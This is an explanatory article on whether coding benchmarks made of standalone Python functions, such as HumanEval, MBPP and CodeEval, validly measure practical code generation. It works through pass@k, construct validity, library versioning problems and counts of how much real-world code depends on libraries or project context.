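# Do coding benchmarks that exclude third-party libraries measure real-world code generation?

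## What is a standalone-function benchmark, and what would make its scores valid?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release new language models, and researchers use them to compare models. In several well-known coding benchmarks, every task is to write one standalone function, which is a short, named piece of code that takes an input, returns a result, and needs only the programming language and the modules that ship with it. Most working programs also use third-party libraries, which are code published by others, such as NumPy for numerical work or Django for websites. Standalone benchmarks exclude these libraries, and researchers disagree about what the scores can show about practical programming.

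### One problem, from prompt to tests

The most familiar of these benchmarks is HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its problem number 42 is about as short as they come. In the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, the prompt begins like this:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1.
```

The first line is the signature, which fixes the function's name and its input, a list with the name `l`. The text after the quotation marks is a docstring, Python's usual place for a description of what a function does. Two worked examples follow inside the docstring; according to the first, the input `[1, 2, 3]` should produce `[2, 3, 4]`. The prompt stops there and the model has to write the body. The reference solution takes one line:

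```python
    return [(e + 1) for e in l]
```

A program then runs the model's code against tests that the prompt did not contain. Problem 42 has three, and these are two of them:

```python
assert candidate([]) == []
assert candidate([3, 2, 1]) == [4, 3, 2]
```

The word `candidate` stands for the model's function, and an `assert` line stops with an error if the comparison after it is false. The remaining test uses a list of nine numbers. Only the empty list goes beyond what the docstring's examples suggest. A solution counts as correct if it passes every test, however it is written, and there is no partial credit. The sample script in OpenAI's scoring software, *human-eval*, gives the model only the prompt, not the tests.

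### HumanEval and MBPP

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built HumanEval to measure Codex, the family of models behind GitHub Copilot. They wrote all 164 problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which included solutions to existing problems. More than ten repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces alone. They say the problems assess "language comprehension, reasoning, algorithms, and simple mathematics", and that some resemble simple software interview questions. They released the set so that others could measure the "problem-solving capabilities" of their own models. Their description of what HumanEval measures does not include using libraries or working inside an existing codebase.

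Problems in this format vary widely in difficulty. The largest Codex model had a 0.9 chance of solving `incr_list` in a single attempt, but a 0.005 chance of solving a problem that requires undoing a shuffle of the characters in a string. It solved 28.8 percent of the whole set at the first attempt, while GPT-3, a general language model without special training on code, solved none.

Much of the earlier work scored a model's program by comparing its text with a reference solution rather than by running tests, but many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often scored higher on textual similarity than correct ones. They also pointed out that human developers judge code by whether it passes tests.

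Mostly Basic Programming Problems, or MBPP, came out in the same year. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python to write 974 problems, each with a short description, a solution and three tests. The solution had to be self-contained, meaning that it runs by itself. The researchers wanted problems that an entry-level programmer could solve, and they present the set as a measure of the ability to "synthesize short Python programs from natural language descriptions". They preferred plain descriptions to the puzzle style of programming contests, which they suspected of hiding the algorithm that a solver needs. In a random sample of 100 problems, 58 were mathematical, 43 involved lists and 19 involved strings, with some problems given more than one label. The median solution is five lines long. Unlike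 HumanEval's prompts, MBPP's prompts include the three tests that the model's code must pass.

HumanEval and MBPP, both from 2021, are now dated. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) lists nine coding benchmarks found in the release reports for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Neither HumanEval nor MBPP is among them, and most of the nine consist of changes to real software projects. Researchers still publish collections of small Python problems, such as the 602 in *CodeEval* (2026). The age and easiness of the 2021 sets are a separate issue from the absence of third-party libraries, since a very hard new problem could need only the standard library and a trivial one could need NumPy.

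### The pass@k score

A language model's output varies between runs, so a single attempt per problem gives a noisy score. Chen and colleagues therefore reported pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated solutions passes all the tests. For each problem, they generated n solutions, where n is at least k, and counted the number c that passed.

To see where the formula comes from, imagine drawing k of those n solutions at random without putting any back. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n, k) possible draws, and C(n − c, k) of them contain nothing but failures. The chance that a draw contains at least one success is therefore:

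pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark score is the average of this quantity over all the problems.

If a model writes ten solutions to a problem and three of them pass, then n = 10 and c = 3. With k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, which is the share of solutions that passed. With k = 5, there are 252 ways to draw five solutions, 21 of which contain only failures, so the formula gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Treating 0.30 as the model's true success rate and computing 1 − 0.7⁵ would give 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. They used 200 solutions per problem for their own figures. With fewer than k solutions, no unbiased estimate exists, and OpenAI's scoring software leaves the figure out.

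The same ten solutions yield 30 percent or 92 percent, depending on k. A high pass@k at a large k is relevant to someone who already has the tests and can use them to pick out a working solution, but not to someone who wants one suggestion from an autocomplete tool. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with a version of Codex that they had trained further on standalone functions. With 100 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one correct solution for 77.5 percent of the problems. When they instead chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the solution to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it was correct for 44.5 percent. They linked repeated sampling to real programming, which also involves several tries and bug fixes, but the link is loose.

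### What "standalone" leaves out

A Python program can use several kinds of ready-made code. Built-ins such as `len()` and `print()` are available without an import. The standard library comes with Python, but a program has to import the parts it needs, such as `datetime` for dates or `json` for a common data format. HumanEval allows these imports. The reference solution to problem 26, which removes from a list every number that occurs more than once, imports the standard module `collections` to do the counting. A third-party library, such as NumPy, must be installed separately. A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions and classes it offers programmers, along with the rules for using them.

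A framework is a third-party library that calls functions the programmer writes. With an ordinary library such as NumPy, the programmer chooses when to call the library's functions, for example to compute an average. A programmer who builds a website with Django writes functions that answer requests from browsers and registers them in the way Django requires, and Django determines when to call them. The framework fixes much of the program's structure, so to write correct code, a programmer must know that structure as well as the names of individual functions.

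*CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 230 Python and 230 Java problems from open-source projects, sorts functions into six levels by what they need in order to run. The level names below are from the paper, and the examples are from an imaginary program that handles invoices.

| Level | What the function needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| self-contained | built-ins only | picks the larger of two prices with `max()` |
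| slib-runnable | the standard library | works out a due date with `datetime` |
| plib-runnable | a public library that must be installed | downloads a price list with `requests` |
| class-runnable | other code in the same class | reads a customer's balance from `self.balance` |
| file-runnable | code elsewhere in the same file | multiplies by `TAX_RATE`, a constant at the top of the file |
| project-runnable | code in another file of the project | calls `convert_currency()` from the project's own `utils` file |

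Only functions at the self-contained and slib-runnable levels are standalone. A function's level reflects only its furthest dependency, so a file-runnable function must use something from its own file but may or may not also call NumPy.

"Not standalone" therefore covers both the use of third-party libraries and dependence on project context, meaning classes, functions and variables defined elsewhere in the same codebase. NumPy is public, so a model's training data may include thousands of examples of its use, but a company's private `convert_currency()` cannot have been in that data, and the model has to be given the relevant file to determine which arguments the function takes. Yu and colleagues count most functions in popular open-source projects as non-standalone, and the models they tested did worse on such functions. However, comparing standalone functions with all others cannot by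 itself show whether library use or project context is responsible.

### Validity belongs to an inference

Whether HumanEval is a valid benchmark depends on what its scores are supposed to show. The theory of validity comes from educational and psychological testing. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) adopt the definition in that field's testing standards, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. A score can therefore support one interpretation and not another. They note that this view is widely held among measurement theorists, but not universal.

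Much of the theory of validity goes back to the psychologist Samuel Messick. His 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* criticised the habit of dividing validity into separate types, any one of which could stand in for the others. He proposed a single concept that combines the various kinds of evidence and includes the social consequences of using the scores. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applied his theory to automatic measures of machine-written text and, like Messick, emphasised validating the inferences that people draw from a score.

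Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate the point with a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person concludes that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Another concludes that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Both rely on the same evidence, but the second conclusion goes much further beyond it. Accuracy on a given textbook's questions is what Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion, which can be measured directly, whereas mathematical reasoning is a construct, an ability that nobody can observe directly and that a test can only sample. "Practical coding ability" is also a construct. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces the method to three questions: what somebody claims, what the test covered, and whether the two match.

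Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test's tasks leave out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a set of Python problems with no task on combining two tables of data in the pandas library underrepresents the construct "data analysis in Python", but not "use of Python's core language", because pandas isn't part of the core language.

Differences between scores can also come from something other than the ability being tested, a problem called construct-irrelevant variance. In MBPP, Austin and colleagues noticed that some of the crowdworkers' problems were ambiguous or used odd function signatures, and they corrected a subset by hand. On 100 problems that exist in both versions, their model's success rate rose from 63 to 79 percent after the corrections. The model had not changed, so much of its earlier failure was due to how the problems were written rather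 than its ability to program.

Whether a benchmark should test library knowledge depends on its construct. If the construct is algorithmic problem-solving, and a model fails a task because it misremembers the name of one option in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, the failure is irrelevant variance, and leaving TensorFlow out makes the test better. If the construct is practical coding, remembering or looking up such names is part of the job, and leaving them out makes the test worse. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) advises benchmark makers to measure only the intended ability and, where a task needs background knowledge that is not the target, to test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. This advice is sound, but it doesn't determine whether library knowledge is background or target. That requires a definition of the construct, which is often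 missing or disputed. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found a definition of the target ability in 78.2 percent of them, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Among newer coding benchmarks, only two of the eight whose purpose Berndt and colleagues could analyse stated it explicitly.

Once the construct is clear, several kinds of evidence can support or weaken an inference from the scores. Content evidence shows how well the tasks cover the construct. For practical coding, it would come from comparing a benchmark's tasks with a sample of what programmers do at work. A benchmark in which 58 percent of the problems are mathematical would probably match that sample poorly.

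Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same ability, as when HumanEval and MBPP rank a group of models in the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed with each other as closely as benchmarks for the same capability did. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a task structure or scoring format agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject. HumanEval and MBPP share both a subject and a format, because each task in them calls for one short Python function, which passes or fails its tests. If they rank models alike, the agreement alone can't show whether the cause is coding skill, general capability or the format.

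Predictive evidence shows that scores predict a related outcome that matters. For a coding benchmark, the outcome might be the share of a model's proposed changes that real projects' maintainers accept. The test does not have to resemble the outcome. A standalone problem set that omits every library could still predict how well a model works with libraries, if both depend on the same abilities.

### Three inferences from one score

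Suppose a model solves 95 percent of HumanEval's 164 problems at the first attempt. The most modest conclusion is that it would solve about the same share of new problems of the same kind: short Python functions with a clear description and a handful of tests. Anyone can check this by writing new problems and counting how many the model solves. The conclusion holds if the 164 problems are a fair sample of their kind, the tests catch wrong answers, and the score is free of contamination (the presence of the problems or their solutions in the model's training data).

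A stronger conclusion is that the model is skilled with the Python language. This is a claim about a construct whose core may be called foundational semantics, meaning what the basic parts of the language do when they run. It includes which variables a function can access, what happens when two names refer to the same list and one line of code changes it, how a loop proceeds, and how an error passes from a function to its caller. Coverage matters more for this conclusion because a model can solve `incr_list` without handling an error or changing the original list. A high score therefore supports the claim only as far as the other problems test those parts of the language.

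The strongest conclusion someone could draw from a standalone score is that the model is skilled at practical coding, which involves libraries, frameworks and existing projects. Standalone problems include none of these by design, so there is no content evidence for this conclusion and it needs other support. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims that rest directly on a measurement from claims that depend on an intermediate construct. A defender of standalone scores could argue indirectly that practical coding depends on understanding foundational semantics, so a model that understands the language well will also manage the libraries built on it. The defender could also try to show directly that models with higher standalone scores perform better on practical work.

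## Why do benchmark makers leave libraries out, and what do they claim for the scores?

A benchmark without third-party libraries is easier to build and run. Anyone with a copy of Python can check a model's answer to `incr_list`, whereas a task that uses NumPy also needs a version of NumPy that works with the tests. That is a good reason to leave libraries out, but it is unrelated to what the scores mean. Some benchmark makers also argue that the omission does not make their scores less relevant to practical work, which is a claim about validity that needs evidence.

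### Installing the libraries

BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 Python tasks that draw on 139 libraries. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) counts 813 tasks that import at least one third-party library. Users have to run the tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps untrusted code from doing harm. The documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, calls for a sandbox with more than 70 Python libraries preinstalled.

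Scoring software can also need special handling for particular libraries. A program that draws a chart with the Matplotlib library may open a window and wait for someone to close it, which can stall a test. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark in six programming languages, changes Matplotlib's settings to prevent this. For C++ programs, it detects which common libraries the code uses and sets the compiler's options to match.

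A benchmark that uses libraries also takes work to maintain after release. BigCodeBench's release notes, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of bigcodebench*, list a missing pandas requirement in one task, web links that a network might block in another task's tests, and repeated repairs to the packaged environment. Since version 0.2.0, the benchmark has run code on a remote server by default, which spares users the setup but still requires someone to maintain the server.

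A working setup can also fail under load. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks for coding agents, models that can read files, run code and revise their work. Many download packages from public servers that limit the number of requests. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the Laguna models stored their own copies of the packages for several tasks so that they could run the benchmark at scale.

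### When versions change

Library developers rename functions, remove options and alter results after a benchmark comes out, so a task that once worked may stop working. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that 12 of its 89 tasks had broken because packages, online services or web pages had changed. The audit detected these cases by rerunning each task's reference solution, because if a solution that used to pass now fails, the environment is at fault rather than any model.

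Older collections have fared worse. For *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), researchers tried to reproduce 90 bugs from published sets of faulty machine-learning programs and failed in 19 cases because of version problems. Two of the sets relied on very old versions of Python and TensorFlow without listing what their programs required.

A new library version can also change a score without breaking the benchmark. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) took 316 BigCodeBench tasks and ran each with newer and older versions of the same libraries. Given only the task description, the model Kimi-K2.5 solved 41.4 percent with the newer versions and 31.5 percent with the older ones. Telling it which versions to use raised the lower figure to 35.3 percent. The researchers had picked libraries with known changes and discarded every task that GPT-5.4 solved under both sets of versions,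 so the ten-point gap applies only to version-sensitive tasks, not to library tasks in general. In a separate test, a one-character mismatch crashed a model's program, which passed an argument called `base_url` to a function that expected `baseurl`.

To keep tasks working as libraries change, benchmark makers usually pin the versions, recording exactly which ones each task needs and always installing those. The benchmark then rewards knowledge of older versions, and a model that has learned the current one may lose marks.

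*TimeMachine-bench*, a benchmark on updating old Python projects, found that 36.8 percent of projects that passed their tests in an old environment failed in a newer one. However, *Yesterday's Code, Today's Dependencies* (2026) points out that the newer environment also had a different version of Python, so the figure mixes changes in libraries with changes in the language. That study held the code and the language version fixed for PHP, a language for websites, and found that the choice of library versions alone moved pass rates by 7.1 percentage points.

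Scores on some library benchmarks change little when the libraries are updated. DS-1000 has 1,000 data science problems that use seven Python libraries. In 2024 its maintainers upgraded the libraries to their latest versions and reported that performance was "not too sensitive" to the versions of the libraries or of Python, according to their notes in Ecosyste.ms' *DS-1000 Data Science Code Generation*. Short calls to the central functions of mature libraries may break less easily than whole projects.

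Library changes can still affect a standalone benchmark, because the software that runs it may use libraries even if the tasks do not. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 27 code repositories for benchmarks of language-model safety, 21 of which use OpenAI's Python library. Version 1.0.0 of that library replaced the old way of calling a model, which caused dependency problems in six of the 21 repositories. Two evaluators independently repaired the code in different ways, which makes results harder to compare.

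### Writing the tests

Library tasks can be harder to test as well as to run. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduces ODEX, a benchmark built from 945 programming questions on the forum Stack Overflow that cover 79 libraries. The researchers ran into three difficulties that HumanEval's simple comparisons avoid.

Some solutions contact a website, which is unsafe and may give a different result each time. For these, the test replaces the real request with a simulated one that always reports success. Other solutions produce random output, so there is no single right answer to compare with. If a function should return random whole numbers from 3 to 5, the test checks that every number is a whole number within those bounds. The last difficulty concerns objects that belong to a particular library. Comparing two NumPy arrays with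 `==` gives a separate true or false for each pair of elements, and an `assert` line cannot reduce these to one verdict. The test has to use NumPy's own comparison:

```python
assert np.array_equal(candidate(a), expected)
```

People who can write such tests are harder to find than people who can write `assert candidate([]) == []`. Wang and colleagues screened 20 undergraduate applicants, gave candidates a five-problem trial, and hired four. Their benchmark averages 1.8 tests per problem, compared with HumanEval's 7.7. When they scored models with one randomly chosen test per problem, the results were close to those from the full set. They concluded that one test is enough for most of these problems, although the comparison cannot reveal errors that all of a problem's tests miss.

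Only the NumPy difficulty comes from a third-party library. Wang and colleagues count the standard library's modules among their 79 libraries, and Python's own `random` and `urllib` modules can produce random numbers and contact websites. A standalone benchmark that covers those modules needs the same workarounds. Excluding third-party libraries therefore removes the installation problem but only some of the awkward tests.

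Faulty tasks are not a decisive objection to library benchmarks either. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) removed 3 percent of the problems in DS-1000, 6.1 percent in BigCodeBench and 7.7 percent in ODEX because their requirements were unclear or their tests had errors. The removal hardly changed how models ranked at detecting invented library functions, the subject of the study. Standalone sets have faulty problems too, as Austin and colleagues found when they corrected part of MBPP.

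### How CodeEval works

The clearest defence of leaving libraries out on principle is in the *CodeEval* paper by Danny Brahman and Mohammad Mahoor, computer scientists at the University of Denver. They wanted a benchmark that works like programming course assessments and shows where a model is weak, rather than giving it a single score. They wrote 602 Python problems in 24 categories, drawing on the textbook *Fluent Python* and their own experience. The categories include sorting, error handling, inheritance and concurrency (running several tasks at once), and each has 20 to 48 problems.

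Of the 602 problems, 374 require a function and 228 require a class, which is a template for objects that bundle data with the functions that act on it. One problem requires a function, `running_sum`, that returns the running totals of a list one at a time. Its tests check that `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` yields 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and that requesting a value from an empty list raises the error Python uses to signal the end of a sequence. This problem tests more of Python's behaviour than `incr_list` does.

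The problems average 2.4 tests each, and a solution earns partial credit for the share it passes, so the scores are not pass@1 figures. Brahman and Mahoor sorted the problems into beginner, intermediate and advanced levels. They gave 15 models the same plain instructions, without worked examples. Overall scores ranged from 21.1 percent for Cohere's Command-R-Plus to 90.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

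### The argument that the omission does no harm

Brahman and Mahoor present the absence of third-party libraries as a deliberate choice. It keeps the focus on the language and on algorithms rather than on "ecosystem-specific tooling", and it lets them test every model under the same conditions. They acknowledge that *CodeEval* does not cover frameworks and libraries such as NumPy, Django and TensorFlow, but write that "we do not believe this limits real-world relevance". Their reasoning can be laid out as three premises and a conclusion:

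1. The scores capture how well a model understands foundational semantics.
2. Foundational semantics underlies reliable practical code.
3. The wide range of scores, and the clear separation between levels of difficulty, show that the measure works.
4. Therefore, leaving out libraries does not limit the benchmark's relevance to practical work.

The first two premises depend on whether skill with plain Python carries over to libraries, which requires separate evidence. Even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because foundational semantics could be necessary for practical code without being the main thing that separates good practical coders from bad ones. Brahman and Mahoor also mention that many developers and researchers care about foundational semantics. That interest is a good reason to measure the subject, but it isn't evidence that the scores are informative about work with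 Django.

Brahman and Mahoor's benchmark leaves out third-party libraries but still tests knowledge of particular APIs, which does not quite fit their reason for leaving the libraries out. Six of its 24 categories, with 132 problems in total, deal with dates, file paths, logging, random numbers, file formats and the web. These problems rely heavily on modules that come with Python, and solving them requires knowledge of those modules' names and rules, much as using NumPy would. GPT-4.1 scored 98.6 percent on dates and 79.4 percent on logging. Brahman and Mahoor suggest that such differences may reflect how often each module appears in a model's training data.

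### What a wide spread of scores can show

Scores from 21.1 to 90.5 percent show that the test separates models, but not what it measures. A benchmark could instead give a point whenever a model returns code with no explanatory text around it. Some models would follow that instruction reliably and others would not, and longer problems might well produce more stray text. That benchmark would also have a wide spread of scores and a gradient of difficulty, but it would measure how well models follow a formatting rule.

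Most of the spread in *CodeEval* scores comes from two models. Command-R-Plus scored 21.1 percent, and the smaller Command-R scored 54.5 percent. The other 13 models scored between 74.0 and 90.5 percent, so excluding these two narrows the range from 69.4 points to 16.5.

Command-R-Plus has a strange profile. It scored 50.2 percent on problems that ask for a class but only 3.3 percent on problems that ask for a function. The contrast is sharper in individual categories:

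| Category | Command-R-Plus | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator overloading | 69.1% | 61.5% | 81.2% |
| Pythonic classes | 75.8% | 90.7% | 95.8% |
| Sorting and slicing | 0.0% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| Random module | 0.0% | 90.5% | 100.0% |

Operator overloading means defining what a symbol such as `+` does to a new kind of object, and Brahman and Mahoor count it among the most challenging categories. Command-R-Plus beat GPT-3.5-turbo at it but scored zero on sorting lists. A model that can write a class with its own addition rule almost certainly knows how to sort a list, so its zero on sorting probably has more to do with the form of its answers than with its understanding of Python.

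The paper's breakdown of errors supports the same conclusion. The figures for the error types add up to about 16.6 percent for every model, whatever its error rate, so they appear to be scaled to a common total. If so, about 95 percent of Command-R-Plus's errors (15.8 of the 16.6 points) were of the type "NoCompletionError", which means that the answer contained no code. Brahman and Mahoor attribute these errors to failed or truncated generation, but the model may instead have written functions in a form that the software did not recognise as code. Both explanations are inferences, and testing them would require the model's raw answers. In either case, Command-R-Plus's score, the lowest in the study, seems to reflect construct-irrelevant variance, though Brahman and Mahoor cite it as evidence that the benchmark works.

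The higher scores raise a different problem. GPT-3.5-turbo, which the paper dates to March 2023, scored 80.0 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scored 84.7 percent. The margins of error are about three points, so the ranges overlap slightly. Perhaps two years of development added little to models' command of basic Python because it was already good. In that case, a model's practical ability could improve a great deal while its score on the basics barely moved. Or perhaps Claude Opus 4 understands Python much better than GPT-3.5-turbo does, and the benchmark doesn't measure the difference. Neither possibility supports the claim that the spread of scores shows the benchmark is relevant to practical work.

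Brahman and Mahoor's other evidence is the separation between levels of difficulty. They report an effect size, Cohen's d, of 0.79 between the beginner and advanced problems, which means the average scores differ by about four fifths of a standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. This compares groups of problems, not models, and shows that models did worse on the advanced problems. That could be because those problems demand a deeper understanding of Python, or because they have longer instructions, less clear requirements or stricter tests.

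The levels are also less distinct than a single effect size suggests. Nearly all of the separation is between intermediate and advanced (d = 0.72). The difference between beginner and intermediate is small (d = 0.15) and not statistically significant (p = 0.067). Four of the 15 models, including GPT-4.1, did better on the intermediate problems than on the beginner ones, although the paper describes a consistent decline for all models.

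Brahman and Mahoor assigned the levels by judging how advanced the concepts were, then checked them against the scores of the same 15 models. This is a reasonable way to test whether the labels match how difficult the problems are for models. But the resulting gap in scores between levels is not independent evidence that the benchmark measures understanding, because any set of problems whose labels match their difficulty would also show a gap.

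Tests that change one thing at a time would give better evidence. If the scores measure a model's understanding of semantics, they should stay about the same when only the requested answer format changes, and fall when a problem keeps its wording and length but depends on a subtler rule of the language. *CodeEval* reports neither comparison.

### A better case for narrow tests

A narrow test can show why a model failed, which a realistic task would obscure. When an agent fails a task in Terminal-Bench, it may have misunderstood the code, chosen the wrong command, run out of memory or needed a package that no longer installs. More than half of the failed attempts that Buchanan and colleagues analysed ended because time ran out. GPT-5.4's score differed by about 20 points between two harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, and most of that gap closed when the time limit was raised.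 The tests were sometimes at fault. In one task, which asks for a single file that works as both C and Python, repairing only the tests raised the pass rate from 5 to 80 percent.

Benchmarks built from real software projects have similar problems. The LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes OpenAI's audit of one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI judged 30 percent of the tasks to be broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

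When a model fails a short standalone problem, the failure has fewer possible causes. In *CodeEval*, GPT-4.1 scored 100 percent on sorting but 73.9 percent on concurrency, which includes cases where two threads change the same variable. Its developers can therefore see which weakness to investigate. A project-level benchmark might never expose that weakness, because few of its tasks would depend on threads and an agent could sometimes work around them.

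This defence is stronger than Brahman and Mahoor's because it does not require the overall score to measure practical work. But it does require precise results within each category, and 22 concurrency problems are too few for that. GPT-4.1's score of 73.9 percent has a margin of error of 16.6 points either way, and the estimates for most of the other models fall within that range. The test must also be free of the kind of failure that seems to have affected Command-R-Plus, since a developer who took that model's zero at face value would try to teach it to sort, which it may already be able to do.

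The diagnostic argument is a reason to use small, controlled tasks, but such tasks can still use libraries. A problem that asks for one pandas operation, in a fixed environment with a good test, is just as narrow as a problem about threads. DS-1000 reports a separate score for each of its seven libraries, so a developer can see whether a model handles NumPy better than pandas. A benchmark maker who accepts the diagnostic argument and still leaves libraries out needs another reason, such as the work of installing and maintaining them or an interest in the Python language itself.

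## How much real programming is standalone?

Yu and colleagues analysed the 100 most popular GitHub projects in each of two languages, Java and Python, and classed more than 70 percent of the functions as non-standalone. That count covers much more than functions that use third-party libraries.

### What the 70 percent counts

Yu and colleagues compiled lists of everything that comes with Python and Java, and of the names of all packages on PyPI and Maven Central, the main public package collections for the two languages. They then used a program to read each function's source file, without running it, and pick out every type, variable and function that the code used but did not define. They used the lists to determine where each of these came from, and so whether the function was standalone.

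Two invented functions show what this method groups together:

```python
def amount_due(self):
    return self.total - self.paid

def average_price(prices):
    return np.mean(prices)
```

The first function uses two values stored in the same object, so it depends on project context but not on a library. The second depends only on NumPy. Both count as non-standalone, and the published total combines the two kinds of dependency.

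A second count gives almost the same figure but uses a different definition. *DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined more than a million functions from 500 Python projects, the 50 with the most GitHub stars in each of ten popular topics, and found that 73.8 percent were non-standalone. But it counts a function as non-standalone only if it uses something that the project itself defines, and it labels two existing sets of NumPy and pandas problems as entirely standalone. By this definition, `amount_due` is non-standalone and `average_price` is standalone.

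The two definitions also give different counts for *CoderEval*, Yu and colleagues' benchmark. Li and colleagues count 146 of its 230 Python problems as non-standalone, while the pass rates that Yu and colleagues report imply 167. The difference of 21 matches the number of problems that need an installed library but no code from the project. Those 21 problems are only 13 percent of the 167, although some of the others may also use libraries. Yu and colleagues chose the problems by hand, so the proportion may not hold for whole projects.

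Nearly three quarters of the functions in Li and colleagues' sample therefore depend on project context, and a standalone benchmark can't test them for that reason alone. Neither count measures how many functions call a third-party library. The 70 percent figure is good evidence that HumanEval doesn't represent most real functions, but weak evidence that libraries are the main omission. A benchmark that added NumPy but had no surrounding project would still miss most of the same functions.

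Both samples consist of popular open-source projects, and a company's private code may have a different mix of standalone and non-standalone functions. Both also give every function equal weight, so a one-line function such as `amount_due` counts as much as one that took a week to write.

### Imports and dependencies

Counts of imports are closer to the question of libraries. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare their benchmark with everyday Python, so they searched GitHub for files that import particular modules. These are some of their results:

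| Module | Source | Files that import it (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| `os` | standard library | 30.2 |
| `sys` | standard library | 24.2 |
| `numpy` | third-party | 21.0 |
| `re` | standard library | 11.8 |
| `pandas` | third-party | 5.9 |
| `tensorflow` | third-party | 4.7 |
| `django` | third-party | 3.4 |

The published list shows that standard-library and third-party modules are both common, but it can't be used to calculate the share of files that use either kind. Its rows overlap, because one file can import both `os` and `numpy`, and it doesn't give the total number of files. The searches also took the form "import numpy", which probably undercounts packages that programmers usually load with a line beginning with `from`. For example, the machine-learning library scikit-learn appears in only 0.2 million files, fewer than half as many as the plotting library seaborn.

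The same researchers counted imports in the standalone benchmarks and found none in 155 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions and in about 82 percent of MBPP's. Neither benchmark uses `os`, the most common module in the GitHub search, which handles files and other operating-system services. Both therefore also cover little of the standard library, a gap their makers could have fixed without installing anything.

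*Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025) has a newer count that does include the total number of files. Of 798,669 Python files, 22.5 percent use NumPy, 16.6 percent use the machine-learning library PyTorch and 8.6 percent use the testing library pytest. At least 22.5 percent therefore import a third-party library. The true share must be higher, since some files use PyTorch or pytest without NumPy, but the overlap between the three is unknown.

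Small scripts may need libraries less often. *Gistable* (2018) examined 30 randomly chosen gists, short pieces of code shared on GitHub, and found that 14 (47%) used no third-party package. Because the sample is so small, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Many gists in the wider collection relied on network connections, configuration files or user input, which HumanEval problems don't involve.

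Other researchers count the dependencies a package declares, meaning the other packages it needs. Averages for PyPI vary with the sample. *PyPitfall* (2025) reports 2.6 direct dependencies per package, and *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025) reports 4.2. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) uses a snapshot from that year in which 718,750 packages have more than two million dependencies in total, or nearly three each. A few packages with long lists raise these averages, and most packages in *PyPitfall* declare fewer than two. Declared dependencies are also weak evidence about individual functions, because a project might call NumPy in every file or in only one.

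The average number of dependencies differs far more between languages than between studies of Python, so no single share of standalone code could apply to all programming. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* gives a mean of 30.9 direct dependencies for projects on npm, the main package collection for JavaScript, and 0.5 for CocoaPods, which serves Apple's platforms. Apple's own system frameworks supply most of what a CocoaPods project needs.

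### Code that avoids dependencies on purpose

Some programmers avoid third-party libraries for good reasons. Each installed package brings in packages of its own, which take up space, slow a program's start and give more outsiders a chance to add harmful code. Even widely used Python packages rely heavily on the standard library. In *The Import Tax*, Pittala (2026) measured how long the 500 most downloaded packages on PyPI take to load, excluding those that load almost instantly or have no main module of their own. The median remaining package spends 68 percent of its loading time on the standard library.

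In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) tested how far programmers can get with the standard library alone. With help from language models, they built *zerodep*, a collection of 44 Python modules that replace popular third-party packages. Each module is a single file that imports only the standard library and copies the interface of the package it replaces, where there is one. They compared each module's output and speed with the original's.

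Of the 44 modules, 19 ran more than twice as fast as the originals, 11 ran within a factor of two of the originals' speed, and 6 were less than half as fast. For the other 8, the relative speed depended on the operation. The faster modules were faster mostly because they omit general-purpose code, such as support for plug-ins, that a narrow task doesn't need. The median module takes up 31 kilobytes, compared with 700 for the original and its dependencies, and loads 2.2 times faster. Together, the replacements remove 88 packages maintained by 128 accounts.

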